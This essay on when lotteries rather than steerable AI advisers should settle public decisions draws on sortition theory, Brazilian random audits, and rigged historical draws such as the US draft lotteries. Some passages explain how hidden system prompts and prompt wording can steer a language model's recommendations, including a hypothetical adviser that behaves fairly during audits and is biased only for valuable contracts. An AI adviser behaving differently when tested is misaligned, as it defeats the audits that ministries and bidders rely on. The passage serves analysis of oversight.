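# Lotteries and AI Advisers in Public Decisions: When It Matters That Advice Cannot Be Steered

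## Lotteries, advisers and capture: the terms of the question

Public bodies settle some decisions by lottery, and they now take advice from AI systems on many others. A lottery uses no information about the merits of the options, so it is useless for finding the best one, but no bribe or argument can affect the result. An AI system can draw on a great deal of information, but the people who build it, configure it or put questions to it may be able to change what it recommends. Political theorists who write about lotteries have long asked when it is worth giving up information to be safe from influence, and AI advice raises the same question.

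Suppose a ministry has to choose one firm for a contract to maintain its computer systems. Five firms, A to E, have passed the checks on price, solvency and competence. The ministry could leave the choice to an experienced official, ask an AI system for a recommendation, or draw lots.

The official has read the bids and may remember which firm ran over budget last time. But a bidder can offer her a job, the minister can promote or move her, and the trade association can supply the figures she relies on. The AI system can process all five bids in minutes, and a job offer can't influence it. But its output depends on the company that built it, the contractor that set it up for the ministry and the official who types the question. The bidders may also affect it through the documents they submit. The draw gives each firm a one-in-five chance, and nobody can change the result by persuasion. But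 if firm C is clearly the best, there is a four-in-five chance that the ministry won't choose it.

Procurement law sometimes uses lots to break ties. In the United States, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Equal low bids* (2026) requires a drawing, witnessed by at least three people, when low bids are equal in all respects and the priorities for small businesses have not broken the tie. The Illinois Administrative Code's *Tie Bids and Proposals* normally uses a drawing for proposals ranked equally after evaluation. Both rules use chance only when judgement has not settled the choice. The contracts awarded without a drawing involve large sums. According to the OECD's *AI in Government*, public procurement comes to roughly 13% of GDP across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

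### Lottery, sortition, capture

A lottery is a procedure that picks among options by a chance event that nobody involved can predict or control. Peter Stone, a political theorist at Trinity College Dublin, bases his definition on unpredictability given the available information, according to a review of his book, *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), on Equality by Lot, a blog for lottery advocates. Stone says lotteries have a "sanitizing effect" because they keep all reasons, good and bad, out of the choice. His colleague Oliver Dowlen calls the moment when human judgement drops out the "blind break".

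People still make decisions around the chance event. Someone has to choose to hold a lottery, and *Taming Chance* (Elster, 2024) points out that someone must also decide, before the draw, how to match the possible actions with the outcomes the chance device can generate. In the ministry's case, somebody writes the list that gives firm A the number one.

Sortition is the choice of people for public office or public bodies by lottery, so choosing a contractor by lottery is not sortition. The word also has a wider, traditional sense that covers any drawing of lots. Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone write in *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*, a report on a 2012 workshop in Dublin, that Stone prefers the narrow sense and Dowlen the traditional one.

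Courts in many countries draw potential jurors from lists of citizens. Organisers of citizens' assemblies invite people at random to deliberate on a public question, usually with adjustments so that the group resembles the population. Popular schools with more applicants than places sometimes draw among them. The United States began to draw the winners of its diversity visas in the 1990s. A few research funders, New Zealand's Health Research Council among them, have drawn grant winners from proposals that had already passed a check on quality. Brazil's federal auditors have chosen by lot which municipalities to inspect, so that no mayor could know in advance whether the auditors would come. (Delannoi and his co-authors also list admission to Michael Jackson's funeral.)

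A school lottery is mainly meant to be fair to families with equal claims. The audit lottery is meant to stop anyone from arranging the result, which is the purpose relevant to capture.

Capture is the bending of a public decision towards a private or factional interest through bribery, threats, appointments or control of information. The political scientist Samuel Bagg uses the word much as he uses "corruption", for the ways wealthy and powerful actors turn policy to their advantage. In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, he writes that such actors can get sympathetic people into office, put pressure on career officials, or profit from the shared blind spots of the class that officials come from. He adds a subtler route, "information capture", in which officials who depend on an industry for their facts end up favouring it by default, even if no money changes hands.

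That last route is the main concern with AI. An AI adviser is an AI system, usually a large language model, whose output informs a public decision or ranks the options. Whoever controls the system controls part of the information that reaches the official, much as the trade association does.

A decision aid is steerable if some party can move its output towards a result that party prefers, and unsteerable if no party can. An adviser that nobody has ever steered is still steerable if its owner could steer it. Some parties may be able to steer an aid when others cannot. For example, a ministry's contractor could rewrite a system that a bidder without access to the ministry's software may be unable to influence.

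### Three things people mean by "neutral"

Sellers and buyers of AI advice often promise neutrality, or something close to it. NASCIO (2025), the association of chief information officers of US states, describes a procurement tool that extracts the main points from vendors' responses and automates their scoring. NASCIO promises evaluations that are "objective, transparent, and defensible". This could mean that nobody can interfere with the scores, that the tool treats all vendors alike, or that the scores are right.

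Suppose a ministry has narrowed its choice to firms A and B and flips a coin, with heads for A. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, and nobody can alter it or influence the result. The coin is therefore unsteerable, but it is not balanced, because it favors A for no good reason. It is also not accurate in any useful sense, because it contains no information about the bids.

The coin also shows why Elster's matching decision matters. An official who has noticed the bias and gets to assign the sides can give a friend the better odds, so the procedure is steerable even though the coin is unchanged. With a fair coin, assigning the sides would give the official no advantage, so balance does provide some protection against steering. The ministry can get that protection even with the biased coin by using a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann. It flips the coin twice. Heads then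 tails means A, tails then heads means B, and two matching flips mean starting again. Each deciding sequence has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the two firms have equal chances.

How much a lottery's bias matters may depend on who knows about it. In *Lotteries and Probability Theory*, Stone starts from the intuitive view that a fair lottery gives every outcome the same probability. He argues that deciding by lottery makes sense only on the "logical" conception of probability, which is roughly probability relative to the evidence. On that conception, a coin with a hidden bias would seem to be fair among people who have no idea which side it favours, but not once one of them found out.

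The Oregon state lottery's purchasing rule, *Identical Bids; Preference for Oregon Goods and Services* in the Oregon Administrative Rules, states the two requirements separately. It requires a drawing that gives each tied bidder "a substantially equal probability of selection", and it also requires that the person drawing have no opportunity to manipulate the result. The 60% coin fails the first requirement but meets the second if nobody can exploit the matching.

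Suppose an AI adviser has the opposite profile. It is perfectly balanced, so swapping the names on bids A and B does not change which bid it recommends. But its owner can change its instructions at any time without anyone at the ministry noticing. An auditor's test therefore shows only how the adviser behaved on the day of the test. The owner can keep it balanced all year and bias it only when a contract is valuable enough.

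Accuracy is separate from both. An adviser that ranked bids by page count would treat all five firms alike but pick badly, even if nobody could tamper with it, while the owner of an accurate adviser could still be able to steer it. In a comment under the review on Equality by Lot, a reader makes a similar point about sortition, that any fully mechanical selection is free of political influence but will probably select corrupt officials if corruption is common in the population.

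The ministry needs to know who could change the recommendation, whether similar bids get similar treatment, and how often the recommendation is good. Evidence on one of these is little help in judging the other two, so "Is it neutral?" is a poor question to put to a supplier.

### What governments use AI advisers for

The US government publishes an inventory of its AI uses. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives a total of 3,611 for 2025, up 105% in a year. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of these. Common types include summarisation and chatbots. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise at 69%, using a higher count for 2024, and notes that clearer reporting guidance probably accounts for some of it.

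Many of these are back-office tools. Agencies classed 445 as "high-impact", meaning that the AI output is the principal basis for an outcome. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the required information on how the agency manages the risks. Between 2024 and 2025, agencies removed 32 uses from the sensitive category, including software that triages threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of these cases, they said the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies could exclude an AI adviser on the same ground even if the official it advises nearly always follows its advice.

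General-purpose chatbots are harder to count, because staff use them for whatever task they have. *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026) reports that more than 70% of staff at the US Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, use at least one language model. They can choose among ChatGPT, Copilot, Grok and Claude. In Britain, over 221,000 civil servants took part in AI training between October 2025 and February 2026 that covered "drafting advice and correspondence", according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. The *Cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* by New Zealand's Government Digital Delivery Agency counted 545 uses at 59 organisations, with policy work among the common areas.

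Governments differ in how they control officials' use of AI. Hosford (2026) reports in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* that Irish departments let civil servants use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to members of parliament or the press. Thomas (2026) found in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that the British Ministry of Defence keeps no central record of such use and leaves individual staff to verify what the tools produce.

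The word "use" is also ambiguous. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots to structure his thoughts. When the campaign group AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom of information request, his ministry replied that he had used no chatbots in his function as minister. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* compares the two statements and points out that a digital minister's thoughts are hard to separate from his function.

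In procurement, the ministry's own field, the Open Contracting Partnership's *AI in public procurement* (2026) collects 37 examples from around the world. Most sort data, answer routine queries or flag suspicious tenders, so Albania's "AI minister" for procurement, Diella, is not typical. A few resemble the five-bidder choice. South Africa's National Treasury has algorithms that score suppliers on socioeconomic criteria as well as competence. Tempe, Arizona, has piloted a tool that drafts the evaluation criteria, which involves the AI before any scoring begins.

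An agency can reserve decisions for humans and still rely on AI. A notice from US Special Operations Command allows AI to highlight strengths, weaknesses and risks in contract proposals, but leaves all final judgements to government staff. The law firm Burr & Forman objects in *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* that when contracts are awarded on overall value, these strengths and weaknesses are essentially the whole basis for the award. According to the notice, the system also does not save the report it generates, so a losing bidder who suspected bias could not examine it.

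### How a language model produces advice

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. It adds one to the text, then repeats the process with the longer text until the answer is complete. Many current models produce a long passage of working in the same way before the answer that the official reads.

The probabilities come from training. The developer runs the model on a very large body of text and adjusts its weights, which are billions of internal numbers, to improve its predictions. The developer then rewards some kinds of answer over others, using human ratings or automatic graders, which shapes the model's tone, its caution and the considerations it tends to bring up. After that, the weights normally stay fixed until the developer releases a new version.

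Every customer of a given model uses the same weights, but the input text varies. It begins with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. The operator might be the ministry or its contractor, and the instructions might include a line such as "give weight to firms with local offices". The official using the model often cannot see them. Her own prompt follows, containing her question and the five bids if she attaches them. The model processes all of this as one text, and any part of it can shift the probabilities.

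Small differences in a user's prompt can substantially change a model's advice. AlgorithmWatch asked a model to answer two e-mails about regulating AI, one from the office of a centre-left German politician and the other from that of a centre-right one. Both asked what the evidence most strongly supports. Although the evidence was the same for both offices, the reply to the first said it better supported strong regulation, and the reply to the second said it better supported caution about regulation, each with medium confidence. The e-mails voiced different worries as well as naming different politicians, so the name alone may not have caused the reversal, and AlgorithmWatch reports that similar changes elsewhere had no such effect.

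In the last step, sampling, the software usually picks the next piece of text at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. Suppose the answer so far is "The strongest bid comes from firm", and the model gives A 60% and B 40%. The choice of that word is random, like the coin, so an official who asks twice may get two different winners. Many systems also have a setting, the temperature, that sharpens or flattens the odds. Halving it from its standard value squares each probability before rescaling, which turns 60 to 40 into about 69 to 31. With the temperature close to zero, the software picks A practically every time.

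This is not a lottery, because what people write can change the odds. The model's 60% depends on the weights, the system prompt, the question and the bids, and a sentence added to any of the last three might raise it to 80%. Nobody could alter the 60% coin, and in the ministry's draw firm A has one chance in five whatever anyone writes.

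## How a lottery shuts out influence

Stone's case for lotteries rests on the sanitizing effect, and so does his warning against using them carelessly.

Bagg's version of the argument starts from the claim that any procedure open to good reasons is also open to bad ones. The official may prefer firm C because it finished its last contract on time, or because it has offered her a job, and either reason can affect the result through her judgement. In a draw, neither the firm's record nor the job offer has any effect. A lottery therefore makes sense when keeping out the bad reasons matters more than letting in the good ones.

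A draw leaves no judgement for a bidder to influence, and that seems to be all Stone's argument requires. The opening claim may still sound too strong, because a ministry can publish its criteria, ban gifts and have two officials score each bid, and these measures surely stop some bad reasons while letting good ones through. But somebody has to apply the criteria and look out for the gifts, and a bidder can try to influence that person.

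When bids are tied, drawing lots sacrifices almost nothing, because the evaluators have already used whatever good reasons they had. Deciding whether to use a lottery is harder when good reasons would still make a difference, because somebody has to estimate how often bad reasons would decide the outcome instead.

Not every use of a lottery depends on excluding reasons. Delannoi and colleagues compare rolling a die because it is quick and cheap to using a knife as a paperweight. Dowlen calls such uses "weak", and calls a use "strong" if excluding reasons itself does some good. He and Stone both think that excluding reasons explains everything lotteries are good for, but they disagree about particular cases. Dowlen thinks drawing a large assembly to resemble the population is a weak use, while Stone thinks it is a strong one. Others, such as Hubertus Buchstein, doubt that any single property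 could explain so much. The dispute matters little for capture, where lotteries are clearly used to exclude reasons.

Delannoi and his co-authors argue that a process can be reasonable as a whole even if one stage is not. This is their answer to the objection that it is odd to defend good government with a procedure that ignores reasons. Officials who owe their selection to nobody may be freer to decide on the merits afterwards.

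### The blind break and what surrounds it

In *The Political Potential of Sortition*, Dowlen (2008) treats the blind break as the defining feature of every lottery. He became interested in the subject through a 1994 proposal to have randomly chosen people monitor the secret services for human rights abuses. Random selection would prevent a minister from choosing monitors who were unlikely to investigate thoroughly.

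The part of the Dublin workshop report that Dowlen mainly wrote covers many of the decisions people make before and after the blind break. Before the draw, someone has to decide who is in the pool, whether service is compulsory and what the job involves. The designer also has to match the job to the abilities of the people in the pool. The Athenians did this partly by having magistrates work in boards of ten, so they could help each other. Training, pay, the length of the term and the work itself come after the draw.

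Influence can return through any of these decisions. Suppose a city draws a planning board from volunteers, and a property developers' association gets all its members to volunteer. The draw may be honest and still produce a board full of developers. Delannoi and colleagues point out more generally that a small group with unusual preferences can become heavily over-represented if the pool contains only volunteers. Compulsory service would prevent this, but it could fill the board with people who don't want to be there.

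Dowlen argues in *Sorting Out Sortition* (2009) that the main political value of choosing officers by lot is to protect the selection from people who would subvert it for private or partisan ends, and that a lottery does this whatever the motives of the people who set it up. Keith Sutherland objects in *The Blind Break and the Invisible Hand, Part 1* (2013) that if a lottery only keeps interference out, it can protect an aristocracy or a monarchy as well as a democracy. Stone replied in the comments that every defence of lotteries has to appeal to some further value, including Sutherland's own defence that a large random sample mirrors the population. An aristocracy could use a lottery to get an accurate sample of the richest 1%.

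Both views seem right. If nobody can steer a procedure, nobody can divert it from its purpose, but that purpose may still be bad.

### Before, during and after the draw

A company that wants a friendly official on a regulatory board can usually lobby the minister who makes the appointment. If the board is elected, the company can fund a candidate. When a lottery fills the board, the company has nobody to lobby or fund before the draw. A person who wants the post in order to take bribes has no better chance of getting it than anyone else in the pool, but this offers little protection if most of the pool also wants to take bribes.

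During an honest draw, there is nothing to influence. Draws are sometimes rigged, but Bagg thinks lotteries are so simple and open that cheating is unusually hard.

Once the names are known, a briber who could not affect the selection knows whom to visit. The Dublin report calls random selection "corruption-proof" but says that later bribery and lobbying are "a different matter". To prevent them, Delannoi and colleagues would have the people selected take office immediately, so that nobody has time to reach them first. They would also either isolate those selected, as courts sometimes do with jurors, or control and monitor who can contact them. If the public can contact them as freely as it can contact other officials, they need further protection.

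Conall Boyle, an economist who founded an international network of lottery advocates, was blunter in the comments under Sutherland's post. He said randomly chosen representatives would be "lambs to the slaughter" unless strict rules governed access to them. He noted that Venice kept its doge a virtual prisoner for this reason.

*Criteria for a representative citizens' assembly* (2019) suggests that long-serving members chosen by lot, with the right to speak, might be more open to lobbying and inducements than politicians, who have to answer to their parties and to voters. It also suggests that there would be less corruption if members served briefly and could only vote, by secret ballot. A secret ballot discourages bribery because the briber can't check how a member voted, but it also prevents the public from finding out who voted for a bad decision.

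### Uncertainty and the Brazilian audits

A lottery can also affect people who are never selected, because they don't know in advance whether they will be. Elster argues that when people don't know who will get what, or when, they lose the incentive to behave opportunistically or wastefully. They also lose the chance to plan for the long term, so he thinks the net effect may be good or bad.

He gives the example of university examinations. He says there is some casual evidence that examiners deliberately vary the topics from year to year instead of choosing them at random. Students could in theory exploit this by skipping whatever came up last time. If the examiners drew the topics by lot, skipping any topic would be a gamble. Students would lose little by being unable to plan, since they are supposed to study the whole course anyway.

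The loss can be larger elsewhere. If a ministry awarded every maintenance contract by lot, a firm would have no reason to bribe anyone, but it would also have little reason to train engineers for work it might never get. Public office may fall in between. Delannoi and his co-authors suggest that if a country filled many offices by lot, citizens might have some reason to learn about politics, since they could expect to serve in one eventually. They couldn't prepare to exploit a particular office, because they wouldn't know which one they'd get.

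Brazil's municipal audits provide the best evidence on deterrence. The federal comptroller's office began them in 2003 out of concern that mayors were stealing federal money. It chose which municipalities to audit by a public draw, held alongside the national lottery, among those with up to 500,000 inhabitants. The first draw picked 26, and later ones usually picked 60. By February 2015 the office had held 40 lotteries and carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016).

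A municipality's chance of selection in any one lottery averaged about 1.3%. Over a mayor's term, that chance ranged from 8.6% in the state of Minas Gerais to 26.4% in Rio de Janeiro. Mayors couldn't work out these figures in advance because the number of lotteries depended on the federal budget and varied from one to seven a year.

Avis and colleagues compared municipalities facing their first audit with municipalities that had already been through one. A lottery had decided which municipalities were audited earlier, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike, and they were similar on nearly all the characteristics the economists checked. Auditors found about 8% less corruption in the previously audited municipalities, counting irregularities that the comptroller's office classed as moderate or severe. An audit also raised the likelihood of later legal action, such as a police crackdown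 or a conviction, by 20%. Corruption fell by 7.5% for each additional audited neighbour in municipalities with local media, where mayors were more likely to hear about the neighbours' audits.

The economists think mayors were guessing at the risk of an audit, and that being audited made them expect more audits. If mayors had known the true risk, an earlier audit should not have taught them anything about it. In the economists' statistical model, fear of legal costs accounts for 72% of the reduction in corruption. There was less support for the idea that voters had removed the worst mayors. The economists also tested whether mayors had learned to hide corruption better and found no support for that.

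The 8% is the effect of having already been audited, not of choosing municipalities by lot, because both groups lived under the same lottery. Avis and colleagues describe an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig that comes closer to testing the threat of an audit. In May 2009 the comptroller's office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. This raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. The proportion of local procurement processes involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

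Neither study compares random audits with audits of the places that look most suspicious, which might well catch more thieves per visit. But someone would have to list those places, and a well-connected mayor could try to get his town taken off the list. The lottery removes that opportunity, although the studies can't show how much difference this makes.

The Brazilian programme also protected the steps after the draw from influence. The comptroller's office chose the projects to inspect at random, and auditors could not add others on their own initiative. Auditors worked in teams, earned high salaries and were hired through competitive examinations. The protection had one gap, because a municipality could not be drawn again until several lotteries had passed (three at first, later twelve). A mayor whose municipality had just been audited could therefore expect no new audit for a while, which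 in Elster's terms gave him back a little of his ability to plan.

### Lotteries against factions

Several parliaments in nineteenth-century Europe chose committees by lottery. In *Bridging the Gap*, Cirone and Van Coppenolle argue that the lotteries were meant to keep factions from capturing the committees while parties were still loose and unstable. Their main case is the French Third Republic's budget committee, which rivalled the cabinet in influence.

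Each year the Chamber of Deputies divided its roughly 580 members by lot into 11 groups called bureaux. Each bureau met briefly, chose three members for the committee and dissolved. This was a partial lottery in reverse order, because the random draw came before the selection by judgement.

Suppose a disciplined faction has 30% of the deputies, or 174, and each bureau of about 53 fills its three committee seats by majority vote. If the faction could decide who sat in each bureau, it could put 27 supporters into each of six bureaux and win 18 of the committee's 33 seats. With a random division, it has about 16 deputies in each bureau, and its chance of a majority in any particular one is well under 1%. A faction with 60% of the chamber would still win most of the bureaux, so the lottery protects against organised minorities but does little against majorities.

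Cirone and Van Coppenolle collected data on deputies from 1881 to 1914. Landowners and owners of capital made up between 10% and 30% of the chamber over the period but averaged less than 10% of the budget committee. Middle-class, younger and centrist deputies held more than their share of its seats. The future American president Woodrow Wilson thought the arrangement well suited "to check the factional ardors of the chamber".

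It also had the drawback one would expect from Stone's argument. Critics complained that the lot could put several deputies with the same expertise into one bureau, from which only three people could advance.

In 1910 the chamber abolished the system, voting 300 to 196 against an amendment that would have kept it. Parties now received committee seats in proportion to their size and filled them from their own lists. The conservatives, progressives and socialists, who were relatively cohesive, tended to support the change. The Radicals had the most deputies but were badly organised and had benefited from the lottery, so they tended to oppose it. Once parties controlled the seats, landed elites became more likely to get onto the committee, and deputies who had recently switched parties became less likely to.

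This fits the theory but isn't conclusive. The bureaux elected the committee members, so their choices may simply show that most deputies didn't want landowners in charge of the budget. The comparison of selection before and after the reform covers only one parliamentary term on each side, because the First World War disrupted what followed. The reform also introduced proportional shares for parties when it removed the lottery, so the two effects are hard to separate.

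The Reichstag of the new German Empire also divided its members by lot into groups that chose committees, with the explicit aim of getting around the parties. Factions almost immediately began to influence the groups' choices, and by 1893 organised parties had abolished the procedure. Parties could instruct their members after the draw, so they didn't need to interfere with it.

Denmark's constituent assembly of 1848–49 used lots partly to stop the pro-democratic left from dominating the committee that would draft the constitution. Sutherland could have cited this to support his objection, because the blind break worked against the people who wanted the most democracy.

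### Can lot-chosen bodies resist capture?

Some writers want to go much further than committees and choose legislatures by lot. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero defended this idea in a 2014 article, and favours separate legislatures that each deal with a single issue. He pointed out that nearly half the members of the US Congress were millionaires and more than half were lawyers or bankers. Legislators chosen by lot would look more like the population, and they wouldn't need rich donors to win their seats.

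Guerrero also thinks that wealthy groups would find it hard to influence people picked by lot in advance. Advertising can make voters like a candidate, but the average citizen won't have followed most issues closely, and an advertisement seen years ago gives little guidance on how to write a law. Landa and Pevnick, in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, reply that campaigners would adapt by promoting broad ideologies instead of candidates. An energy company, for instance, would have reason to shape what the whole public believes about climate change, since anyone might end up in the legislature.

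Landa and Pevnick's more serious worry is what happens once the legislators take office. An elected politician who sells favours to an industry risks losing the next election, but a legislator chosen by lot will leave office anyway. If a trade association gets a reputation for giving good jobs to helpful former legislators, the best way to profit from winning the lottery is to be helpful. No explicit bribe is necessary, so there may be nothing to prosecute.

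They consider several remedies and find problems with each. A sense of civic duty would restrain some people, but relying on it is risky when selling out pays so well. Severe punishments, which many historical systems used, would scare cautious people away from serving, so the legislature would no longer resemble the population. Making service compulsory as well would solve that problem, but they think it would restrict freedom too much (they mention *The Hunger Games*). It is also not enough for the legislators to resemble the population, because once in office they all have an interest in generous salaries and pensions for legislators.

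Shortening the term leaves less time for corruption, but new legislators depend on civil servants or lobbyists to tell them what the existing laws do. Civil servants who dislike a policy can also delay it until the next group arrives. Lengthening the term gives legislators time to learn, but it also gives lobbyists time to get to know them. Landa and Pevnick conclude that there is no clear reason to expect less capture under lotteries than under elections. They reason from incentives, since no country has a purely lottery-chosen government to study. Their argument shows that an honest selection is weak evidence that the resulting body will resist pressure, though it doesn't show that lotteries would be worse than elections.

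Bagg accepts much of this criticism for legislatures. Legislation is open-ended, he says, and even gifted people would need years to form independent opinions on everything a legislature decides. In the meantime they would depend on facilitators and experts, who would become very powerful and attract lobbyists. Guerrero's single-issue bodies would reduce the amount to learn, but someone would still have to divide up the issues and set priorities among them, which may be the most important decisions.

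Bagg proposes giving randomly chosen citizens a much smaller job. His "citizen oversight juries" would meet for a few days or weeks to decide whether a particular government ruling had favoured a private interest at the public's expense. Everyone selected would have to serve. The jury would have a yes-or-no question and a standard of proof fixed in advance. For a defence contract, challengers might have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the winner had manipulated officials, while for a large merger they might only have to show harm to the public interest. The jury could overturn the ruling or, in a weaker version, send it for further review.

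This partly answers Landa and Pevnick. Jurors have no careers in government to protect, and companies get little time to cultivate them. Cash bribes and threats remain possible, but Bagg thinks the police can deal with these more easily than with an unspoken promise of a job. Such a promise could still tempt a juror, but a company would find it harder to make credibly to twelve strangers in a fortnight than to a legislator over several years.

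Even a legislature that resisted capture would face a democratic objection. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that citizens would have to defer to people they had not chosen, without a sense of whether the resulting policies rested on reasons they could reasonably accept. Landa and Pevnick, who cite her 2015 article, add that citizens could protest but would have no formal way to hold the legislators to account. Lafont and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati later wrote a book criticizing lottery-chosen legislatures, *The Lottocratic Mentality*. *On Two Anti-Democratic Uses of Sortition* likewise argues that a fully empowered legislature of this kind is incompatible with rule by the people. In his exchange with Sutherland, Stone conceded that if the United States chose its legislature by lot, nobody would have any input into its selection.

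Because a lottery excludes all reasons for choosing one person over another, it stops a company from installing its favourite, but it also stops voters from removing a legislator who has done badly. This objection is weaker against a body that elected politicians or courts can overrule, and weaker still against a jury with one question to answer. Landa and Pevnick themselves see a use for randomly chosen bodies that inform elected officials without binding them.

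Jurors need information even when the question is narrow. Suppose the ministry sets up one of Bagg's juries to decide whether an official improperly favoured firm C. The ministry draws twelve citizens by lot, so none of the bidders could have arranged for a friend to be among them. But the twelve know nothing about computer maintenance, so someone has to explain the bids to them. If one person writes the briefing, that person can push all twelve in the same direction, however carefully the ministry ran the draw.

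*Criteria for a representative citizens' assembly* acknowledges the same weakness in larger assemblies, which would be "entirely at the mercy" of the information and advocacy they receive. Training members doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to choose the trainers and decide what counts as relevant. Bagg would therefore have two openly partisan advocates, one for each side, supply most of the information. Both would try to steer the jury, but the jurors would know it and would hear each advocate answer the other. They would lose that protection if their information came from a single supposedly neutral source, whether that source was a civil servant or an AI adviser.

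## How draws are rigged and how they can be verified

Anyone who controls one part of a lottery can steer the result, even if everyone else involved is honest. The ministry's draw has five parts: the pool, the number of chances each firm gets, the matching of numbers to firms, the source of the random numbers, and the rule on drawing again.

### Where draws have gone wrong

Renaissance Florence filled many public offices by drawing names from bags. Officials called accoppiatori normally put in the names of all citizens who had been voted fit for office. After Cosimo de' Medici returned from exile in 1434, his supporters gained control of this job. For long periods they put only a handful of trusted names into the bags for the Signoria, the city's governing council. The city still drew names every two months, but almost any result was acceptable to the Medici. An official at the ministry could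 do something similar by finding reasons to disqualify three of firm C's rivals, which would raise C's chance from 20% to 50%.

The weights can go wrong even when the pool contains the right people. Elster describes the New Jersey case *State v. Long* (1985), about the selection of jurors in Atlantic City. The source list had about 180,000 names, but only 130,000 people lived there in the relevant age group, so almost 40% of them had a double chance of selection. Officials also sorted names by the fifth letter of the surname. As a result, some panels had many Jewish names, such as Wiseman and Feldman, and others had many Italian ones. The court held that these practices violated the defendant's right to a jury drawn from a cross-section of the community. The duplicates may have been an accident, but anyone who can enter a name twice can do it on purpose. (Unequal weights are not always a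 fault. In its land lottery of 1832, Georgia openly gave orphans and veterans of the Revolutionary War two chances each.)

Officials can also cheat if they match numbers to people after the draw. To counter suspicion of this, the organisers of the 1917 American draft lottery announced the men's serial numbers several days before the draw, so nobody could later give a friend a lucky number (Fienberg 1971, *Randomization and Social Affairs*).

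Elster retells the best-known case of a rigged random source, the story of Darius. Darius and his competitors agreed that the Persian empire would go to the man whose horse neighed first at a certain place on a certain day. Darius arranged for his horse to be with a mare there beforehand, so he could expect it to neigh. Elster suggests two safeguards for draws that depend on natural events. The parties can use a past event that none of them knows about, since nobody can change it. And if one person proposes the event, another should decide which outcome stands for which option, much as one child cuts the cake and the other chooses a slice.

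The American draft lotteries of 1940 and 1969 failed to produce a random order, though no fraud is known. In 1940 officials had to put 9,000 numbers in random order. They sealed the numbers in capsules, packed these into boxes of about 100 in roughly consecutive order, and emptied the boxes into a glass bowl. The bowl was too small, so they added a plastic collar. Witnesses said the paddle used to stir the capsules didn't reach deep enough. No number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. Fienberg reports that this would happen by chance less than once in 15 × 10⁴⁰ times.

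The 1969 draw used birthdays to set the order in which the army would call men up in 1970. Officials put the January capsules in a box, pushed the February capsules into them, and continued month by month through December. The January capsules therefore went through eleven rounds of mixing and the December capsules only one. A colonel shook the box and carried it up three flights of stairs, and the captain in charge thought this mixed the capsules further. Nobody stirred them after they went into the bowl.

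In a fair draw, the average position for each month should be close to 183.5. *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?* (Johnson, Dawes and Conley, 2019) reprints Fienberg's averages, which were 201.2 for January and 121.5 for December. Low numbers went first, so men born late in the year were at greater risk. Somebody challenged the lottery in court for not being random enough, though apparently nobody asked a judge to reject the use of a random draw. Samaha's *Randomization in adjudication* reports that a federal judge took the challenge quite seriously.

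Bad mixing makes a draw open to capture as well as unfair. Someone who knew how the officials had loaded the box could have guessed which dates would come up early, and whoever chose the loading order could have protected a friend.

The rule against drawing again matters most when a computer does the drawing, because outsiders can't see how many times it ran. Suppose an official privately reruns the ministry's draw until firm C wins. This takes five runs on average, and the chance that C wins at least once in ten runs is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The official can still truthfully say that the winning number came from a fair random generator.

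### What a single result can show

If firm C wins the ministry's draw, its rivals may suspect that someone rigged it. A fair draw would pick C one time in five and a draw rigged for C would pick it every time, so C's win slightly supports their suspicion. But the same reasoning would apply whichever firm won.

Elster thinks judging a draw by one outcome is especially unreliable because people have poor intuitions about randomness. He cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people about distributing twenty marbles at random among five children. The subjects thought four marbles each was a less likely result than 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3. The even split is 25% more likely if it matters which child gets which number.

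A result can sometimes prove that a draw was bad. The 1940 lottery put thousands of numbers in order, which gave statisticians plenty to test, whereas the ministry's draw produces only one winner. But no result can prove that a draw was good. Elster imagines a teacher who chooses ten of twenty pupils by matching the class list to a random-looking string of zeros and ones. If the teacher picked the string, the pupils may well suspect favouritism, however random it looks. Even a string that alternated between zeros and ones would be acceptable if it came from a device they knew to be unbiased.

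Trust therefore has to come from the procedure. John Tukey, a Princeton statistician who helped repair the draft lottery, wrote in testimony he drafted for a Senate committee in 1970 that "randomness does not lie in the appearance of a single result" but in what people know about the process.

The revised lottery of July 1970 followed much of his advice. The National Bureau of Standards supplied 25 random orderings of the dates and 25 of the numbers from 1 to 365. Someone picked one of each, and officials loaded the dates into one rotating cylinder and the numbers into another in those orders. They used black and white capsules to test how long mixing took, and turned the cylinders for an hour before the draw. They paired each date drawn from the first cylinder with a number drawn from the second. To rig this draw, someone would have had to interfere with several steps that different people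 controlled.

### Quotas and false answers in citizens' assemblies

Organisers of citizens' assemblies face a harder problem than draft officials, because typically only 2% to 5% of the people they invite accept. Some groups, such as college graduates, also tend to accept more often than others. The organisers therefore set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, and use software to choose a panel of volunteers that meets all the quotas. The computer scientists Bailey Flanigan and Ariel Procaccia, with co-authors, developed much of the software now in use.

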